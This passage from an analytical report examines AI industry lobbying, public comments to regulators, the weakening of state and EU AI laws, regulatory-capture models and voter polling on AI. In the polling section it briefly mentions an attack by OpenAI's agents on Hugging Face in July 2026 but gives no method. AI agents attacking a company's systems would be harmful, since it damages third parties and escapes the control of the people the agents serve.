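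Evidence that officials can check is more useful. A developer with records that prove the cost is high will show them, and officials will rightly lower the strictness to 0.5. If high-cost developers always had such records, officials could infer from a developer's silence that its cost was low. But suppose high-cost developers have the records only half the time. Then there is a one-in-three chance that a silent developer's cost is high, and officials choose 0.75. Low-cost developers get a weaker rule than they should, because officials can't tell them apart from high-cost developers that lack proof.

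Lobbying that gives officials information can improve a rule and still favor the industry. The size of both effects depends on whether officials can verify what they hear and whether anyone else can supply the facts they lack. A political contribution may also buy a meeting at which a company presents its evidence, so some economists argue that a cap on contributions could leave officials less informed.

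Interest groups can also convey information through endorsements. In Grossman and Helpman's analysis, a group's endorsement has no effect on an election if the issue only moves money between the group and everyone else, because other voters treat the endorsement as a warning. It can have an effect if the group's interests partly overlap with those of other voters. The same reasoning suggests that a developer's support for a safety bill should reassure legislators only if they think the developer would also gain from lower risk.

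### What the disclosures reveal

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each was a company record. OpenAI reported $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025 in its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), so its quarterly spending rose by about 72% in nine months.

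Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than newer AI companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Alphabet spent $5.3 million in the second quarter and paid for 111 lobbyists (Issue One, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day to*). Anthropic's spending started lower but has grown fast, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*).

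Estimates of total lobbying spending differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter. The three amounts above add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, but that doesn't explain why the companies' own figures fall short of the total. Spending rose on either count. The second-quarter figures Issue One collected for the same companies add up to $4.42 million, which implies a rise of 31%.

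Lobbying on AI extends well beyond AI developers. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI issues that year, according to the campaign group Public Citizen's study *Generative Influence* (2026), as reported in Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). The study also counted lobbying on data centers and autonomous vehicles, so it covers much more than safety rules.

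The filings contain little information about what the lobbying achieved. Filers report a good-faith estimate of their spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, using one of three accounting methods. Nvidia used a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the one in the lobbying law, so their figures are not exactly comparable. The totals also don't show how much was spent on safety rules. Anthropic's listed issues included children's online safety, export controls and electricity costs from data centers, and OpenAI's included cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

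Companies that list a bill in their lobbying disclosures don't have to say whether they support or oppose it, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight, and OpenAI's recent support for mandatory audits is hard to reconcile with his claim.

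These expenses also differ from the payments in Grossman and Helpman's model, which go to politicians. The expenses pay for lobbyists' time, much of which goes to supplying information, so an analyst can't use them to estimate *a*. The filings cover only federal lobbying, so they leave out what companies spent to influence rules in Albany, Denver or Brussels.

### Who gives evidence to regulators

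Before a US agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Agencies also invite comments before settling on a proposal. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, supplementary files and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked the results against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared six kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented many times.

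Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though individuals cited fewer still. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal case to the associations that represent them.

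More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. These 38 included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities.

The study found little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators through public comments alone. But it counts citations, and a developer's main advantage may be unpublished knowledge, such as how its own safety tests work, which it can describe without citing anyone. The study also could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to rules.

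Earlier work on other subjects, which Tran and colleagues review, has reached mixed conclusions. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments, and that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. He argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

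### New York: the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act changed considerably after New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments with legislative leaders, then signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass the amendments in its next session.

| Clause | Legislature's version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
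| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The final law also dropped the original bill's annual audit. In the model's terms, strictness fell, mainly because the law no longer let the state stop a release and it cut the penalties for violations to a tenth.

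Technology companies and their trade associations had opposed the bill, and most of the changes moved in the direction they wanted. That is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it. The sponsor lost a congressional primary after a super PAC campaigned against him, but this happened too late to have caused the changes. Legislators may have feared such a campaign in advance, which would fit the model's account of a threat that costs little.

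The other explanation is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's SB 53, which had become law that September. The revenue threshold and the lower penalties are close to California's, and SB 53 has no ban on releasing a dangerous model. President Trump's order against state AI laws, also in December 2025, gave the states another reason to act together.

A wish for uniformity and pressure from developers are difficult to separate as explanations because the industry also wanted New York to copy California. Both would have favored a longer reporting deadline, since California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so neither explanation accounts for the whole text. California had already dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 because of opposition before New York copied the bill, so lobbying in Sacramento may have weakened New York's law even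 if lobbying in Albany achieved nothing.

### Colorado: the AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law targeted discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Although it was not about frontier models, it met similar resistance. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses using the systems also had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact, notify the people affected and let them appeal.

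In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI law from February to June 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Telling people about an AI decision costs a business little, while testing a system for discrimination costs more and may reveal something that the business then has to fix.

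Businesses had asked for changes since 2024, and the surviving clauses were the ones that cost them least. The exchange model would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if legislators had come to believe that the original duties were unworkable, whether or not the industry had persuaded them. Polis had reservations about the law when he signed it and asked legislators to revise it, so he may have needed little persuading.

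Lawsuits may also explain why Colorado weakened its 2024 law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged it, and Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote it before any court had ruled. Legislators may have preferred a weaker law to the risk of losing it entirely. The federal campaign against state laws can't explain the first delay, though, because Trump did not order the Justice Department to form its task force until December 2025. Opposition within Colorado had already been strong enough to postpone the law.

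### The European Union: high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems with uses that the Act lists as sensitive, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

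The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the first of those dates back 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second back 12 months, to August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The change is chiefly a delay, since the main duties remain in the law.

A delay can still forfeit a significant share of a rule's benefit. If the best version of a rule would have brought the same benefit every year for ten years, losing the first 16 months removes about 13% of the total. In the audit example, permanently lowering strictness from 1 to 0.63 would do the same damage. The delay also gives opponents more time to seek more amendments before any company has paid to comply.

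The main evidence of industry influence is timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly rejected a pause that month, but in November it proposed a delay.

The Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late. Companies rely on these standards to learn what a general duty, such as adequate human oversight, requires for a particular product. Without them, a provider might spend heavily and still fail to comply. This is a serious reason for a delay, and it would have existed without any letter from chief executives. It fits the Commission's first proposal especially well, because the duties would have started once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law fixed the dates instead, so the duties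 will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so the EU depended on the industry for the information it needed to apply its own rules on time. These experts may be involved simply because they know the subject, and nothing here shows that they slowed the work down.

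## When does a regulator come to serve the firms it regulates?

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency favors the firms it regulates over the public in decision after decision, often without fresh lobbying. A developer persuading an agency to drop one audit requirement is not, by itself, capture. A legislature can reverse one bad decision more easily than it can repair a captured agency, which will keep making similar decisions and will also advise the legislature on the next law.

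Some researchers use "capture" more broadly, for any harmful policy that results from industry influence, including a law that a legislature weakens. The amendments to New York's RAISE Act might count as capture under that definition, but they could not under the narrower one, because no regulator had yet applied the law.

### Stigler and Peltzman

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation usually serves the regulated industry. He based this claim on the state's power to compel people to do things, which no private firm has. An industry can profit from that power by getting subsidies, keeping out new competitors, weakening substitutes for its products, or having the state fix prices.

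Stigler used US oil import quotas to explain why an industry might prefer rules to cash. The quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, though he thought the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms.

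He also tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less of a threat from trucks. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train.

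Later readers have qualified the theory. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the theory's weaknesses. Stigler himself described limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms gain more influence than their market share would give them, official procedures cause expensive delays, and outsiders get a say.

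In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman built such limits into a more general model, in which the regulator wants political support from both the industry and the public. The regulator favors the industry only until another favor would lose more support than it gained.

Suppose an agency can waive up to ten audit requirements. The first waiver gains it 10 units of support from developers, the second 9, the third 8, and so on. The first also loses it 2 units of public support, the second 4, the third 6, and so on. The agency will grant three waivers, because the fourth would gain 7 units and lose 8. If a serious accident made the public angrier about waivers and doubled these losses, the agency would grant two. In both cases, developers get some waivers but not all ten.

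Peltzman later noted that a rule can benefit the public and still favor large firms, according to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022). For example, US drug approval requires expensive trials, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or merge. Evidence that an AI audit duty helps large developers would therefore not by itself show that the duty is bad for the public, or that developers have captured the regulator.

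### An agency that can hide what it knows

Stigler and Peltzman explain why a regulator might want to please an industry, but they treat the government as a single decision-maker. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) instead uses a three-level model in which Congress relies on a separate agency to regulate a firm.

Suppose a utility company's costs are either 60 or 80, and only the company knows which. Congress has to allow it 80 to be sure of getting the service, so a low-cost company makes an extra 20, called an information rent because it comes from knowing something the regulator does not. Congress sets up an agency to investigate, and the agency sometimes finds proof that the costs are low. The company would then pay up to 20 for the agency to report finding nothing.

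In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can hide evidence from Congress but can't forge it. Influencing the agency is therefore more useful to a group that wants evidence hidden than to one that wants it disclosed. They conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed. In a working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, they reject the idea that the group willing to pay most always captures the regulator.

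The same structure fits an AI safety agency:

1. The legislature requires developers to delay the release of any model that fails a safety test.
2. A developer learns that its model has failed.
3. An official at the agency may find out as well.
4. The developer can offer the official a favor for keeping quiet.
5. The official reports the failure, in which case the release is delayed, or says that the agency found nothing.

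### What keeps the official honest

Let G be what concealment is worth to the developer, *k* the value to the official of each unit the developer spends on favors, and B what the official gains by reporting instead of staying silent. The developer will spend at most G, so the official can receive at most *k*G. The official reports the failure if

B ≥ *k*G

Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the developer, and each unit it spends is worth *k* = 0.2 to the official. The official must then gain at least 20 from reporting. If the gain were only 15, the developer could buy silence for 75 and still be 25 better off. *k* is well below 1 because the developer can't safely hand over cash and has to use indirect favors, such as a future job, which may be worth only slightly more to the official than the next best job.

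The official's gain from reporting could be a bonus, a promotion, professional pride or the avoidance of punishment. If one in four concealments is discovered and the penalty is 80, avoiding punishment alone gives the official an expected gain of 20.

| Remedy | Change in the example | Gain from reporting that each official needs | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the information rent | Concealment is worth 50 | 10 | A milder penalty for failure gives developers less reason to build safe models |
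| Make favors costlier | Each unit spent is worth 0.1 to the official | 10 | Limits on later jobs may deter experts from joining the agency |
| Reward disclosure | The official's gain from reporting rises to 20 | 20 | Officials may exaggerate weak evidence |
| Add a second monitor | The developer has to silence two officials | 10 | Two teams need staff and access to the model |

Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of capture leads Congress to reduce what interest groups have at stake and to let regulated firms keep less of any money they save. The firms then have less to hide, but also less reason to become efficient.

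For AI rules, this creates a conflict between strictness and honest enforcement. Suppose concealment is worth 100*s*, where *s* is the strictness of the audit duty, because a stricter duty raises the cost of a failed test. If officials gain 12 from reporting, they will be honest only if *s* is 0.6 or less. An honestly enforced duty at *s* = 0.6 has a net benefit of W(0.6) = 4.2, compared with 5 for the full duty. If concealment destroyed more than 16% of the full duty's net benefit, the weaker duty would be better for society. A legislature that wants the stricter rule therefore also needs a more reliable agency.

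Rewards for disclosure work best if the evidence is hard to dispute. A failed AI safety test may be open to dispute, because the result can depend on how hard the testers tried to get dangerous behavior out of the model. An official could then exaggerate a danger to earn the reward, or play it down without hiding any document. A second monitor helps with both problems only if the developer can't influence both monitors with the same favor. An auditor the developer hires would therefore be a weaker check than one the state pays.

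The condition covers deliberate concealment, but an agency can be captured without dishonesty. *Law Proofing the Future* and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describe ways this can happen without a bribe. An official who hears mainly from developers may come to believe that a worrying result is unimportant. A bonus for reporting problems would not help, because the official would not see a problem to report.

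### Why AI regulators may be exposed

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make an industry more prone to capture, and that AI has all three. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it. An agency also needs access to a model to test it, and a developer that delays access can keep the agency from finding problems with it.

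Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the high fixed cost of training pushes the market for the most capable models towards a few producers, which could increase regulatory capture. In such a market, an agency has few companies to learn from, and its staff have few potential employers at the frontier. They add that concentration could also make AI safer by easing the race between developers.

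Universities could supply independent expertise, but most academic computer scientists have at some time worked for large technology companies or received money from them, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). These ties don't prove that their advice is biased, but they make it harder for an agency to find a second opinion that a skeptical public will accept as independent.

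The movement of staff between government and industry, known as the revolving door, gives companies a legal way to reward officials. ProMarket (2021) includes later employment among the rewards politicians can receive in Stigler's account. Even without a deal, officials may avoid offending a possible employer. But the prospect of a job can also encourage rigor, because an official who finds serious flaws in a developer's tests demonstrates a skill that developers pay for.

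Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. In the United States, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Both men had contacts that their new employers could use, but neither case shows that an official made a decision in return for a job.

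Banning such moves would make it harder for agencies to hire people who have worked on advanced models, whose expertise they need. Public funding for computing power and technical staff would make agencies less dependent on developers while still letting them hire from those companies. Longer waiting periods before officials may join a company they regulated would lower *k* if they were enforced. One expert on AI policy said in a 2024 interview that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields because they don't know the industry well.

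AI regulators also have some protection against capture. Journalists watch the leading developers closely, and a developer's rivals gain if its failed test becomes public. California, New York and Illinois all regulate the same few companies, so each state can act as a second monitor for the others. Federal law would remove that check if it displaced the states' rules and left a single national regulator.

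Other industries may push regulators in the opposite direction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that lawyers, media companies, universities and health care providers have reason to fear competition from AI and could try to influence a central regulator. The paper treats this as an argument against creating a central regulator. But as in Peltzman's model, pressure from opposing groups also makes it harder for developers to dominate an agency. The resulting compromise may still have little to do with safety.

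### What experts said in 2024

The most detailed early evidence on capture in AI policy comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Thirteen interviews were with US experts and four with experts from European or British organizations. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

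Researchers showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. They gave examples such as presenting regulation as a threat to America's race with China, or promoting companies' own safety policies as a model for the law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, control of information in 9, and influence through high status and through the media in 7 each.

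A former congressional staffer explained why companies like to argue about technical details by comparing such arguments to debating strategy with the military, which knows more of the relevant statistics and can easily produce new ones. An official can lose an argument to a developer in this way without being offered anything.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them doubted that regulatory barriers matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Stigler's theory centers on barriers to entry, so it may be a poor guide to what developers want from regulators, at least in the period the interviews cover.

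Most of the experts interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their findings as evidence that it had. The sample was small and not random, and showing the experts a list of mechanisms may have affected which ones they mentioned. The interviews took place before the state laws on frontier developers existed, so the experts could say little about enforcement.

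### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms companies may use to capture regulators, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and sponsoring events. They based the list on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts.

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They filtered more than 24,000 search results by source, then by keywords such as "OpenAI" and "regulat", then by reading the titles, and sampled from what remained.

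Two researchers read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. They agreed exactly on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles.

The count can't show how common capture is. The researchers chose articles about AI regulation, and the 25 from the forum came from a collection compiled to study capture. The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Companies also lobby in private, so a low number may reflect what journalists could find out. To estimate how often capture happens, researchers would need a list of regulatory decisions that included those the industry lost.

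Many of the 249 instances would not be capture in the narrower sense even if every label were correct. Breaking a copyright law, for example, counts as a mechanism, but a company can break a law without any influence over the regulator, perhaps because it expects to win in court or not to get caught. The list is more useful as a guide to conduct worth investigating.

The count also cannot show what the conduct caused. Birhane and colleagues did not compare cases where companies used a mechanism with similar cases where they did not, or measure whether policy changed as a result. They say they did not set out to measure the extent or causes of capture, but they also call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which would need stronger evidence than these counts provide.

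### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. A researcher should first give a defensible account of the public interest, and then show that the industry's efforts moved policy away from it. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, adapted partly from Carpenter's work, excludes policy failures that industry did not cause and industry influence that does not harm the public.

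The audit example shows why an account of the public interest has to come first. Suppose an agency halves the strictness of an audit duty, from 1 to 0.5, after meeting with developers. The public loses 1.25 if the social cost of audits is 5s², the lower of the two considered earlier, but gains 2.5 if it is 10s², the higher one. The meetings and the decision are the same in both cases, so a critic who doesn't know the cost of audits can't tell whether the agency gave in to pressure or learned something.

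People also disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy, competitiveness and preventing harm. A decision that looks like capture to someone who cares most about safety may look like good policy to someone who cares most about growth. The researcher therefore has to state which goal they are using, so that others can dispute it.

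Even when people agree on an agency's goal, it can be hard to establish why the agency changed a rule. Its records could help if they showed what its technical staff recommended before meeting with developers, who asked for each change, and what evidence they gave. A pattern over many decisions would be more convincing than one case. An agency that relaxes rules when developers bring good evidence, but never tightens them when good evidence supports doing so, would be a likely case of capture.

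### Can safety advocates capture the agenda?

The R Street Institute worries that safety advocates can also sway officials. It argues that repeated meetings with advocates can change how officials understand AI, especially since most officials start with little knowledge of the subject, and can lead them to focus on possible harms and neglect other views.

This could happen, and Wei and colleagues would not have detected it because they studied only influence by companies. But the institute's evidence is mostly about public concern and the number of bills. It cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. The poll can't show whether advocates created that concern or shared it.

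The same standard of proof should apply to both sides. A critic has to defend an estimate of the risk from advanced AI before describing the result of the advocates' influence as capture. That influence makes policy better if the danger is as great as the advocates believe, but it could lead to rules whose burdens outweigh their benefits if they greatly overstate it.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, interest groups can benefit when an agency hides information that would hurt them. A developer wants officials to hide a failed test, while a safety group might benefit if they hid a passed one. An agency that has to publish every result is harder for either group to capture.

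## Do elections push politicians towards AI safety rules or away from them?

Most American voters say they want stricter AI rules. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported in October 2026 that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, but Congress had still not agreed on a law. A politician who votes for a safety rule may gain little from its supporters and lose a lot to a few well-funded opponents.

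### Support and salience

Voters choose between candidates who each hold positions on many issues. A voter who favors AI audits may still choose a candidate who opposes them but whose policies on taxes or abortion they prefer. An issue's effect on an election therefore depends on support multiplied by salience, the weight voters give the issue when deciding how to vote. In November 2026, most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

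Donors and local employers can act on one issue at a time. A donor can give money solely because of a candidate's position on AI, and a company can make a local investment depend on a single decision.

Suppose a district has N voters. A share *p* of them favor the audit duty and a share *q* oppose it. Of those in favor, a share σ would change their vote over the issue, and of those opposed, a share τ would. Hostile advertising would cost a supporter of the duty another M votes. A legislator who backs the duty then gains

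N(*p*σ − *q*τ) − M

The figures below are invented. The district has 300,000 voters, of whom 70% favor the duty and 20% oppose it. At first, 1% of those in favor and 2% of those opposed would change their vote.

| Situation | Votes gained from supporters | Votes lost to opponents | Votes lost to advertising | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,100 | 1,200 | 1,500 | −600 |
| All undecided voters come to favor the duty | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,500 | −300 |
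| 2% of supporters vote on the issue instead of 1% | 4,200 | 1,200 | 1,500 | +1,500 |

Backing the duty leaves the legislator worse off even if every undecided voter comes to support it, but better off if one more supporter in every hundred decides their vote on the issue.

### What the polls measured

Many polls on AI regulation ask people to choose between caution and speed. Examples include the polls in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a Gallup poll cited in Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

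| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Should regulation put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first? | 80% to 19% for the public interest |
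| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of other countries? | 73% to 23% for safety |

These majorities are large, but none of the questions mentioned a particular duty or its cost, and few people would say they oppose protecting the public interest. Respondents also disagreed about who should act. In the December poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. A month later, 63% of respondents in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) said they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

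CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop, partly because of a belief that the United States had to compete with China.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in March 2026. In an NBC News poll, 20% of voters thought Republicans handled AI better and 19% thought Democrats did, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). A party might therefore win votes by taking up AI safety, but voters might not credit it for doing so.

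Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Support for strict workplace rules depended heavily on what AI would do to jobs.

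Salience is harder to measure than support. In December 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress published a poll in which 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who backed a ban on state AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The question included nothing else about the candidate, whereas in an election voters would also have to consider the candidate's party, other positions and opponent.

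A better measure compares AI with other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy ranked first, at 84%. AI was very important to 54% of those who supported Democratic candidates for Congress and 34% of those who supported Republicans. Even these figures overstate AI's weight, because respondents could call any number of issues very important. Pew's percentages add up to 823, so the average respondent chose about eight.

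Politicians respond to what they think voters care about, and their staff either underestimated AI's importance to voters or had reason to discount it. In an April survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% named AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, the top answer.

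In the November exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That is a large share for a new issue, but roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters chose their single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

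NBC and CBS both reported that more than half of voters gave the issue this much weight, but the two results may come from the same interviews. Six news organisations, including both networks, shared one exit poll in 2025 (CBS News, 2025). If they did so again in 2026, the second report adds no evidence to the first.

### Did the hacking incidents change people's minds?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a policy problem. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like one, because a harm that people had warned about had now happened to a named company.

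The polls show little change in attitudes afterwards. In August, Reuters/Ipsos found that 36% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and in September it found that 39% did. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had about as many, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the increase could be chance. The August poll also came after the attack itself, so it would have missed any immediate reaction.

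A longer comparison supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters that AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Worry had already been rising before the attack. The December 2025 Fox News poll found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier.

Comparing different polls can produce misleading trends. In March 2026, 57% of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In November, two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. The gap of nearly ten points doesn't establish a rise, because the questions were different and the exit poll covered only people who voted. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data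 centers*, 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society, the same figure as in March.

The October poll suggests that people had hacking in mind. In it, 73% of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell how much of this concern the attack caused.

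A focusing event can also raise salience without changing anyone's opinion. In the invented district, a one-point rise in σ was enough to change the legislator's decision while support stayed at 70%. No pollster has published answers to the same salience question from before and after the attack, so this effect is possible but unproven. The attack could also have influenced legislators by routes other than voters. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules two months later, and the request may have influenced legislators more than a small change in the polls.

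### How a super PAC can win without spending

A legislator who expects an expensive campaign against them may drop a bill before anyone buys an advertisement. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that technology investors launched in August 2025, followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies in both parties.

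Suppose such a group can afford to attack four legislators, and an attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by 15 percentage points. Without an attack, supporting the audit duty would raise that chance by 5 points. If one legislator supports the duty alone, the group will attack that person, whose chance falls by 10 points overall. If 40 legislators support it together, each has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. The expected loss from an attack is then 1.5 points, so supporting the duty raises each legislator's chance of re-election by 3.5 points on average.

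The legislators break even when 12 of them support the duty, because a one-in-three chance of losing 15 points cancels the gain of 5. Each supporter's risk falls as more join, so a legislator who expects fewer than 12 supporters has reason to stay quiet. If all of them expect the others to give in, the group can block the duty without spending anything. It would spend money mainly where the threat had failed or where it wanted to punish someone as a warning to others.

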